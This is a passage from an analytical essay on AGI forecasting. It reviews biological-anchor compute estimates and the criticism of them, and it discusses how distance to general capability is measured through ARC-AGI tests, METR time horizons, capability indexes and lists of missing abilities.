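| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with tasks that take hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tasks that take years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
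| Human lifetime | What one brain computes while a person grows up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems have computed since neurons appeared | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome | 10³³ | 10% |

The three neural-network anchors start from Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Cotra multiplied it by ten because she expected engineers to use computation somewhat less efficiently than nature does. At about ten operations a second per weight, that gives a network of 10¹⁵ weights, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-3 had. She then used scaling laws to estimate how much training such a network would need. That amount depends on the horizon, which is how long the system has to work before it gets feedback on its performance. The horizon is at most a second for playing a slot machine, but may be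 ten years for founding a company.

For the evolution anchor, she multiplied the time since neurons appeared (10¹⁶ seconds) by the number of animals alive at any moment (10²⁰) and by an average of 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal. The average is so low because nearly all animals are tiny worms, and the rest hardly affect the total. The estimate leaves out the computing power a developer would need to simulate the animals' environment when rerunning evolution, so it may not be the generous upper limit it looks like.

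The listed weights add up to 90%. The remaining 10% is probably the chance that none of these amounts would be enough. Tom Davidson, who later extended Cotra's method, notes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that the method lets a forecaster assign some probability to the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough with today's ideas.

Cotra treated the growth of knowledge as a steady improvement in efficiency, with the compute requirement halving every two to three years. This turns Yudkowsky's rule into something a forecaster can calculate. If A(t) is the efficiency gained since 2020 and R₀ is the requirement with 2020 methods, then R(K(t)) = R₀ ÷ A(t), and AGI arrives when

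C(t) × A(t) ≥ R₀

The left-hand side is effective compute. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the compute in the medium-horizon anchor would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, many times what the world produces in a year. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit set by the size of the economy.

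Combining all this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The range is wide because the anchors differ by up to 17 orders of magnitude.

### The case against the anchors

Yudkowsky doesn't think we can learn much about R from any of these biological numbers. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once machines can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that chips and neurons use energy very differently. He argues that they will also use computation very differently, and that people take the computation comparison more seriously only because they understand less about it.

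Alexander makes a similar point by imagining a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist decides that a ship will too once it is as big as the Moon. He takes the Moon to be 350 kilometres across (about a tenth of its real diameter), starts from a 200-metre ship in 1858, and assumes that ships double in length every 18 years. That takes 10.8 doublings, which puts space travel in 2052, the same year as Cotra's median. Alexander admits that he fudged the numbers to get that date.

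The analogy is unfair in one respect, because making a ship longer doesn't get anyone closer to space, while more compute has made AI systems much more capable. But it is fair about the target, because the scientist chose the Moon's size since he could measure it, and forecasters choose the brain's computation for much the same reason.

Yudkowsky also objects to treating new ideas as a steady gain in efficiency. If the compute requirement halves every two to three years, methods became roughly 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. A team in 2006 with 50 times the compute should have been able to match the AI of 2021. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to work out how to train networks with more than a few layers, and it's hard to believe that a bigger computer would have let them build GPT-3.

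In the replies to Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra, tested this in chess by comparing Fritz, which won the 1995 computer championship, with a modern program. Modern algorithms would have won the championship with about a fiftieth of the compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by much more than a thousandfold. By that measure, hardware mattered more. But he found that algorithms mattered more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old ones couldn't make good use of that much computing power.

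Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that each algorithm has a range over which more compute helps a lot, and that new algorithms mainly extend the range. This fits well with later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the transformer's advantage grew with scale. A yearly efficiency figure may therefore work for a few years at a time but fail over thirty. If the methods of 2020 reach the end of their range before they reach AGI, R₀ has no finite value, because no amount of compute would be enough without a better method.

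Yudkowsky expected new ideas to bring AGI earlier than Cotra's median. In his dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy points out that the need for new ideas could also delay AGI, since the missing idea might take decades to find or might need even more compute than present methods. Moravec, for example, had expected AI too early. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the essay, gave a reason the delay might be short. Like Moravec, he thought that more computing power helps researchers find new approaches, and computing power has grown by many more orders of magnitude than the number of researchers.

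### A limit on the date

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, thought Yudkowsky was attacking a claim the report didn't make. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), he argues that the method is meant to bound the date of transformative AI, not pinpoint it. Suppose training a huge network by brute force would work and becomes affordable in 2052. By then, somebody will probably have built transformative AI, either that way or by a cheaper method. New ideas can only bring the date forward, because the expensive method would still work.

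Cotra had written much the same in her report. Her model gives the probability that a developer could afford enough compute by a certain year, not the probability that transformative AI will exist by then. She expected the model's probabilities to be too high for years as close as 2025, since developers might still lack the data or testing they needed. She expected them to be too low for years as distant as 2075, because people would probably have found a different route by then. She treated the result as a rough central estimate because these errors are in opposite directions.

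This reading of the report answers much of Yudkowsky's criticism but makes the result less informative, since an upper limit of 2052 is consistent with AGI in 2027. Karnofsky accepts that the report shouldn't change the mind of someone who expects AGI soon for reasons unrelated to biology. His own median at the time was about 2060, while some people he knew had read the same analysis and arrived at medians no more than 15 years away.

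The limit also holds only if the compute-heavy route works. Yudkowsky suspected it wouldn't, and expected GPT-3's exact design, scaled up as far as Cotra imagined, to stop improving at about the level he thought GPT-4 would reach. Karnofsky thought a fairly similar design, with decades of further innovation, probably would work. Later models are far more capable than GPT-4, which counts somewhat against Yudkowsky. But their developers added new methods, such as those behind reasoning models, so nobody has tested GPT-3's exact design at the scale Cotra imagined.

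Another reason he distrusted the median was "Platt's law", a joke among forecasters that every AI forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report fits the joke, with a date of about 2050. But predictions by related methods vary more than the joke suggests. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), in 1999 Moravec changed his date to 2040, 41 years away, while Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg said in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. Karnofsky adds that "a few decades" may have been a good answer for the past few decades.

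Epoch AI's interactive model estimates R without biology by deriving an upper limit on it from scaling laws. Roughly, an AI should be able to do an expert's work if it can write text as long as a scientific paper that no one can distinguish from the expert's. Under its default settings, the interactive model gives a high chance of transformative AI by 2050, though Epoch AI says this isn't its overall view. The method replaces assumptions about the brain with an assumption that the scaling curve continues far enough, which no existing theory can guarantee.

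### What went wrong with the growth rates

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander returned to Cotra's forecast. He thinks she was right that AI would improve through larger training runs and that effective compute would be a useful measure of progress. In his view, her date was about twenty years too late mainly because one input, the rate of algorithmic progress, was too low. She had assumed about 30% a year, but he puts the true figure at about 200%, meaning methods became about three times as efficient every year.

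Cotra based her estimate mostly on a study of image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a halving every two to three years instead, because she thought progress would be harder on a broad task than on a narrow one with a clear score. Alexander says later research suggests that progress is faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet used up the easy improvements. Even a halving every 16 months, which is equivalent to progress of about 70% a year, would have been too slow.

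Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. At least one early critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, noticed the warning and the thin evidence behind the number, but Alexander missed how much the input mattered. In 2022 he tested the model by speeding up algorithmic progress while also slowing the fall in computing prices, lowering the limit on spending and changing the weights. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, which made the model look insensitive to its inputs. He would have learned more by changing one input at a time. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the model for using single values instead of ranges for inputs like this one. He thought this was part of the reason the model was overconfident.

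The 200% figure is in dispute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects claims that training efficiency has been growing exponentially. It argues that some of the apparent gain comes from tuning software to particular hardware, which always reaches a ceiling. Other advances, such as teaching a model to handle images, aren't gains in efficiency.

In 2023 Davidson published a model that uses Cotra's method for R but allows AI to speed up AI research before AGI arrives. In the full report, which Open Philanthropy published, his best guess is that AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20% of them, weighted by their economic value. In the model, as AI takes over more of these tasks, research on chips and software speeds up, which shortens the time to AGI.

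Alexander reports that Davidson's model predicted AGI in about 2030 when John Crox put in Epoch AI's newer growth figures in 2025. Those figures alone moved the date at which AI could automate the whole economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox got to about 2030 by also cutting the compute requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². He justified the cut by guessing that the best systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, then using Davidson's estimates to work out how much more effective compute it would take to do them all.

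So a guess about R still heavily affects the forecast for 2030. Crox's guess has one advantage over the anchors, which is that it starts from what AI systems can do rather than what brains or worms compute. But it needs a curve that links effective compute to the share of tasks AI can do, and no theory gives the shape of that curve. Crox's most pessimistic scenario assumes slower growth and a wider gap between 1% and 100% of tasks, and puts full automation in about 2035. The most optimistic scenario puts it by the end of 2026, which now looks almost certain to be wrong.

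Alexander's growth figures also need care, because he uses 3.6 for two different things. Epoch AI's data, as he reports them, show physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year and methods improving 3-fold, for a total of 10.7-fold after rounding. But he also says that Cotra and Davidson expected a *total* of 3.6-fold a year. Crox gives about 2.5-fold for Davidson's original model and about 12-fold for the updated one. Cotra's own assumptions for the years after 2025 point to the lower number as well:

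1.32 (cheaper computation) × 1.41 (more spending) × 1.32 (better methods) ≈ 2.5

She expected faster growth before 2025, so 3.6 could be an average over some longer period, or it could be a slip.

One critic of Alexander's review thinks it is far too kind to Cotra's report. The critic argues that the report was wrong, that Yudkowsky's dialogue was right, and that the report's many calculations only made bad guesses look respectable. Rough estimates work when every input is roughly right. If five inputs are each off by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the answer will typically be off by less than a factor of five. If one input is off by an infinite amount, so is the answer, and averaging it with other guesses from the same process doesn't help. The critic compares the anchors to an economic forecast that gives a 10% chance to the return of Christ and another 10% to the arrival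 of helpful aliens. Even if these extremes cancel out, anyone who saw them would doubt the rest of the forecast.

The critic also disputes Alexander's claim that the paradigm hasn't changed. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as its predecessor. Much of the recent progress came from letting models reason for longer while they answer, which Cotra's model left out. Alexander thinks this change was too small to be the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky had in mind. Another defence of Cotra is that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so developers can't rely on it indefinitely. The critic's argument is stronger, because if a system's abilities depend on how much compute it uses to answer, then C(t) can't be training compute alone, and a forecast based on training runs will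 miss part of the progress.

But both Alexander and the critic judge Cotra's date prematurely. There is still no agreement that AGI has arrived, so nobody can yet say whether 2052 was too late. Alexander rejects 2052 mainly because most forecasters now expect an earlier date, and he finds 2030 persuasive partly because it matches their forecasts. The record so far shows that Cotra's growth rates were too low, but not whether her estimates of R were any good.

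### What an error in the requirement costs

Alexander describes Cotra's forecast as a matter of crossing about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the time this takes is

years = orders of magnitude ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Where the figure comes from | Years to cross twelve orders | Years added by three more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
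| 2.5-fold | Crox, for Davidson's original model | 30.2 | 7.5 |
| 3.6-fold | Alexander, for what Cotra and Davidson expected | 21.6 | 5.4 |
| 10.7-fold | Alexander, from Epoch AI's data | 11.7 | 2.9 |
| 12-fold | Crox, from Epoch AI's data | 11.1 | 2.8 |

Starting from 2020, growth of 2.5-fold a year gives a date of 2050, close to Cotra's median. Growth of 3.6-fold a year gives about 2042, which is another sign that 2.5 is closer to what she assumed. Growth of 10.7-fold a year gives about 2032.

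The last column shows why knowing R matters less when compute grows fast. If an estimate of R is off by a factor of 1,000, the forecast date moves by 5.4 years when compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and by only 2.9 years when it grows 10.7-fold. The best argument for forecasting from compute without a theory of intelligence is that a forecaster can be badly wrong about how much compute AGI needs and still get the decade right.

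However, the argument depends on fast growth continuing. Crox thought the current pace could last only until about 2030, because after that a single company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of models. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from 2020 to 2030 and 2.5-fold a year after that, crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes until 2034. If AGI needs three orders of magnitude less, it arrives in late 2028, between five and six years earlier. If it needs three more, it arrives in late 2041, more than seven years later. Underestimating R therefore shifts the forecast date further from the true one than overestimating it by the same amount.

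Errors can also be much larger than three orders of magnitude. Moravec allowed for mistakes in his estimate of the brain's computing power, but he based his 1988 forecast on a machine that could run a mind and left out the computation needed to train one. His supercomputer would perform about 3 × 10²⁰ operations in a year. If training takes 10³³ FLOP, as in Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, he was short by more than twelve orders of magnitude, which would mean a delay of 44 years at the rate implied by his own "seven years".

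Growth in compute doesn't help if a missing idea makes R infinite. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance that no amount of compute will be enough with present methods, the calculation can never raise the probability of AGI above 70%, however fast compute grows. In the other 30% of cases, AGI depends on when somebody finds the missing idea. More compute may help them look for it, as Shulman suggests, but the growth curve doesn't show when they will find it.

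Fast growth does mean we will soon learn more about R. Effective compute was about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and if it grows 10.7-fold a year, it will pass 10³³ in about 2030. Four of Cotra's six anchors, with 65% of the weight, lie at or below that level. If we treat each anchor as an exact number and AGI still hasn't arrived by then, those four are ruled out, leaving 35% of the weight. The 10% that probably represents no amount of compute being enough would be more than a quarter of that remainder. A forecaster who first thought a missing idea unlikely would then have to take it much more seriously.

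## How is the remaining distance to general capability measured?

Growth in compute shows how fast developers are moving, but not how far present systems are from general capability. To estimate that distance, researchers have to look at what those systems can and can't do. Some build a test around an ability they think AI lacks. Others put every system on a continuous scale, or list the abilities that an AGI would need and present systems don't have. All of these methods rely on assumptions about what intelligence is, and those assumptions conflict.

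### ARC-AGI

The ARC puzzles are based on Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. If he is right, AI systems mainly lack the ability to cope with problems unlike any in their training, so a good test should contain only such problems. He released the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. ARC Prize, a non-profit he later co-founded to run the test, released the next two.

ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved for years. In 2024 ARC Prize offered $600,000 for a score above 85%, and over 1,430 teams raised the record from 33% to 55.5%. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' report, calls the lack of a winning score "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Within weeks, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a set of puzzles that ARC Prize doesn't publish. o3 used far more computing power than the contest allowed, so a solution within the contest's limits may not have existed.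 But anyone who had taken the lack of a solution as a sign that much distance remained had almost no warning of o3's score.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks whether o3's ARC score shows intelligence or a weakness in the test. One reason to suspect the test is that every ARC puzzle comes with solved examples. A system can guess a rule, check it against the examples, and guess again, but much real work offers no such check before you have to act. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the top systems of 2025 used such guess-and-check loops.

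ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the format and made the puzzles harder. The best contest entry that year scored 24%, while a commercial system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% at $30 a puzzle. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, report 13% from a program with no neural network, for $0.000035 a puzzle. They think this shows that symbolic reasoning can produce some fluid intelligence. The result could equally show that a narrow search program can solve part of ARC-AGI-2 if the right ideas about grids and objects are built in. Their score is also for the public puzzles, which anyone can study beforehand.

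ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, changed the format to small turn-based games with no instructions. The test-taker has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the first two versions as tests of static reasoning and says the third was expected to also require exploration, planning and memory. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. The best AI system scored 0.5% at launch, and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports scores below 1% for every frontier system.

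Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress the record when it gets long. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its best result on the Standard harness.

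The arrangement of Astra's memory affected its score more than the reasoning setting did. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies because it treats every model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with it. The adapter is arguably better for comparing Astra with people, who could remember their own earlier thoughts while they played. It is a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW did this too, when it set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. On that harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* had already shown in July 2026 how much such differences in setup can affect scores.

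| Version | What a task asks | What its makers wanted to test | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids | Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 55.5% in the 2024 contest, then 87.5% for o3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with harder rules | The same, after o3's success | 24% in the 2025 contest, 54% for a commercial system |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Work out and win a game without instructions | Exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning | 0.5% in March, then 62.7% or 99.9% for Astra in September |

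With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This contradicted ARC Prize's prediction that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more actions than a person. Astra's notes contained compact rules for how each game worked, in a shorthand it made up as it played.

ARC Prize still didn't call Astra an AGI. It had warned at launch that a top score wouldn't prove a system was an AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Another reason for caution is that the action count leaves out experience from training, which Chollet's formula includes. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would look as efficient as one that had never seen a game.

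### Measuring by the length of the task

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with no top score. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR first timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then ran each model about eight times on each task and, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, fitted a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written like this:

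ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × ln(h ÷ t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. A model with a 16-hour horizon would then complete 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated the 50% horizon for three models released in 2025: 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. In the spring of 2026, METR measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours were unreliable because the task set contained too few tasks that long.

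When a model passes nearly every task, the data cover only the top of the fitted curve, so its 50% horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time, depends on how the analyst extends the curve. Suppose a model completes 90% of eight-hour tasks, so its odds of success are 9 to 1. Its 50% horizon is 72 hours if the curve's slope, β, is 1, but only 24 hours if β is 2. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that results were becoming more sensitive to such choices. Correcting one mistake in the fitting had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

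In November 2026, METR replaced the task set with one that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR estimated how long people would need for the added tasks, which is less reliable than timing them.

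Time horizons treat a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, although routine data entry can take a week and a decision that takes an experienced manager a minute can require good judgement. Models did much worse on the new METR tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

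AI companies' own records point the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed real research tasks without help. In October they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. OpenAI also gives success rates by length. If we treat its two groups of tasks as taking three hours and six hours, and draw METR's kind of curve through them, we can roughly estimate a time horizon for OpenAI's research:

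| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but the 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% figures are a long extrapolation from two points. However, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gets 16 minutes for OpenAI after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's tests are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR's human times come from skilled people who may not know the field. An expert might be up to ten times faster, but that would explain only part of the gap.

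Naam concludes that the charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. That is probably right for work that has to succeed most of the time without supervision. It's less clear that AI is improving as slowly as the 80% figures suggest, because researchers may give agents harder work as the agents get better, which would hold the success rate down.

### Indexes and their units

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many tests into one number. It assigns a capability C to each model and a difficulty D to each test, and the predicted score depends on the gap between them:

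score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The constant α differs between tests. The index can place hard and easy tests on the same scale, so it can compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI fixed the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but no score on the index marks AGI.

Measuring capability with a single number assumes that it is roughly one thing. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164 overall, but on software tests alone Fable leads by 167 to 164. Scores also depend on the choice of tests. In October 2026 a rival index, from Artificial Analysis, switched to a set with many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* reports that the scores of Chinese open models then fell by tens of per cent, although the models had not changed.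 The old tasks may have overstated their ability, or the new ones may favour expensive American models.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has equal units. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody knows whether a rise from 130 to 140 on a capability scale is as big an improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 put four models in the same order as scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8, yet progress is steady on the first scale and accelerating on the second. If Lewis is right, these scales can show which model is better but not how much better, so they can't show how far models are from general capability.

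The objection applies to METR's conclusion, after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that this refers to scores on well-specified tests. "Twice as fast" therefore means twice as many points a year, which is twice as much progress only if each point represents the same amount of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

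On the ten-ability test from Hendrycks and colleagues, which has an end point of 100%, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A straight line through those two scores reaches 100% in early 2029. But both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, so none of the 30-point gain came from that ability. A forecaster who extends the line assumes that developers will solve memory by that date.

### Lists of missing abilities

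People who focus on such gaps often list the missing abilities instead of giving a score. Continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, appears on most lists. A new employee may be clumsy in the first week and excellent after six months. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it starts each job with the same weights and whatever notes it can consult.

In an October 2025 interview with Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, listed continual learning and better handling of images and of computers among the missing capabilities, and thought it would take about ten years to work through the problems. He also stressed reliability, judging from his years on self-driving cars at Tesla that going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. OpenAI's research figures are consistent with this, since success at the 50% level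 improved much faster than at the 80% level. Demis Hassabis has similarly named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency, and complains that a system can win medals at mathematics olympiads and still make elementary mistakes.

Sutskever's main concern is learning from few examples. In his November 2025 interview, he said that models generalise far worse than people do and pointed to teenagers, who can learn to drive in about ten hours. Yann LeCun has long argued that language models lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan, and that they won't gain these by learning from text. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", systems that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings. Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that models form the concepts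 people use, even when they get the right answers.

These lists differ partly because the researchers disagree about what intelligence is. LeCun's makes sense if intelligence starts with perceiving and acting in the physical world, as it did for animals. Karpathy's reads more like a description of what a good employee can do. Nobody can show that any of the lists is complete, or that each item needs a separate discovery. Astra's two scores suggest that engineering can sometimes make up for a missing ability, since carrying its reasoning forward provided much of the benefit of better memory. Astra also learned small games from less play than people needed, which is evidence against Sutskever's concern, though only for small games.

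The best-known survey comes from a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This supports the view that current approaches lack something, but not the view that AGI is far away. It's also unclear which approaches counted as current. François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, called language models a dead end in a 2024 podcast and thought OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years, as Afifi-Sabet recalls in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Systems built on language models have since beaten two versions of his ARC-AGI test. But *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) argues that this kind of progress took more than scaling up the old methods, and reasoning models do work differently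 from the models he was criticising.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI has already reached human-level intelligence. They define general intelligence as competence across many fields with enough depth in each. They point out that people don't have to be perfect or know everything to count as intelligent, and argue that an AI doesn't have to think the way people do. They cite an experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual people.

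On this view, the items on the lists distinguish people from AI but aren't required for AGI. The case of Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form most new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, supports this argument. He still had normal intelligence by ordinary tests, and if he was intelligent, a system can be intelligent without continual learning. But he couldn't have held most jobs. OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work, would therefore still require continual learning, while Chen and colleagues' definition doesn't. They may be right about the word "intelligence", but that wouldn't show that AI can do most of what people do at work.

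### When a test is passed

Each time a system passes one of these tests, some people conclude that AGI is closer, and others conclude that the test measured the wrong thing. Researchers can partly settle who is right.

One way to measure the remaining distance is to give a system a new test of the same ability. After o3's success on ARC-AGI-1, the released version of o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Most people find both versions manageable, so o3 can't have acquired the general ability to work out new grid rules as people do. Later systems did far better on ARC-AGI-2, and then Astra did well in a different format, which is harder to explain as a trick for one kind of puzzle. The time from a test's release to AI systems' success on it has also shortened, from five years for ARC-AGI-1 to six months for ARC-AGI-3. This may mean that AI systems are becoming more general, or that developers now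 pay more attention to the tests.

Researchers can also look at how a system gets its answers. In a 2025 study that Mitchell co-wrote with Claas Beger and others, models had to solve simpler ARC-style puzzles and state the rule behind each one. When the puzzles came as text, the best models matched people's accuracy but relied more often on surface patterns that the puzzles' designers hadn't intended. When the puzzles came as images, accuracy fell sharply, but the models still stated many of the right rules. So accuracy alone can overstate or understate a model's ability. Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 are encouraging by this standard, because they describe how the games work.

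If a test measures an important missing ability, a system that gains the ability should also improve at other things that need it. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the ARC-AGI-3 score on the Standard harness rose by 55 points, but the Epoch index rose only from 162 to 166. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on that index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so the improvement elsewhere amounted to a little less than one doubling. Either most other tests don't need what ARC-AGI-3 measures, or a modest general improvement was enough to take Astra past a threshold on ARC-AGI-3. In both cases, a jump on one test is weak evidence of how much closer AGI has come.

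The same pattern seems to have continued with OpenAI's next model, released in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. That is one reviewer's impression, though METR's results on judgement point in the same direction.

In December 2024, Chollet proposed a more conclusive test. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This test needs no theory of intelligence, but it can't measure how far away AGI is. ARC Prize looks for tasks that AI fails, so it will keep finding a gap as long as one exists, whether large or small.

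People who list the abilities AI systems still lack could make their lists more informative by predicting what else a system would do once it gained one of those abilities. Someone who thinks the main gap is continual learning could predict that a system with that ability, left in a job for six months, will improve as much as a good new employee does. If a system passes every memory test but doesn't improve on the job, the tests measured something other than continual learning. If it does improve but still can't do most jobs, the list left out other abilities those jobs require.

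## How have forecasts moved when the distance was reassessed?

When a system passes a test that people expected to last for years, forecasters have to decide whether to move their dates. They may move them because of new evidence about what AI can do, a new estimate of what AGI requires, or a new definition of the event they are forecasting. Many published revisions mix these causes, and some correct a mistake in an earlier calculation. Only new evidence about what AI can do shows directly that systems have improved, and the other changes can move a date by years without any such improvement.

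### Cotra

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, from the 2052 given in her report on biological anchors two years earlier. She did so partly because larger networks had kept improving and some results had come surprisingly fast. She also thought it more plausible that training on short tasks would be enough, which would reduce the compute needed. Finally, she had begun to picture a less demanding threshold, an AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Such a system could arrive well before one that has transformed the economy, so we can't attribute the whole twelve-year change to progress in AI.

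Her later forecasts are narrower and easier to check. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), she forecast the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing at that rate would give somewhat under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because the recent trend might be faster.

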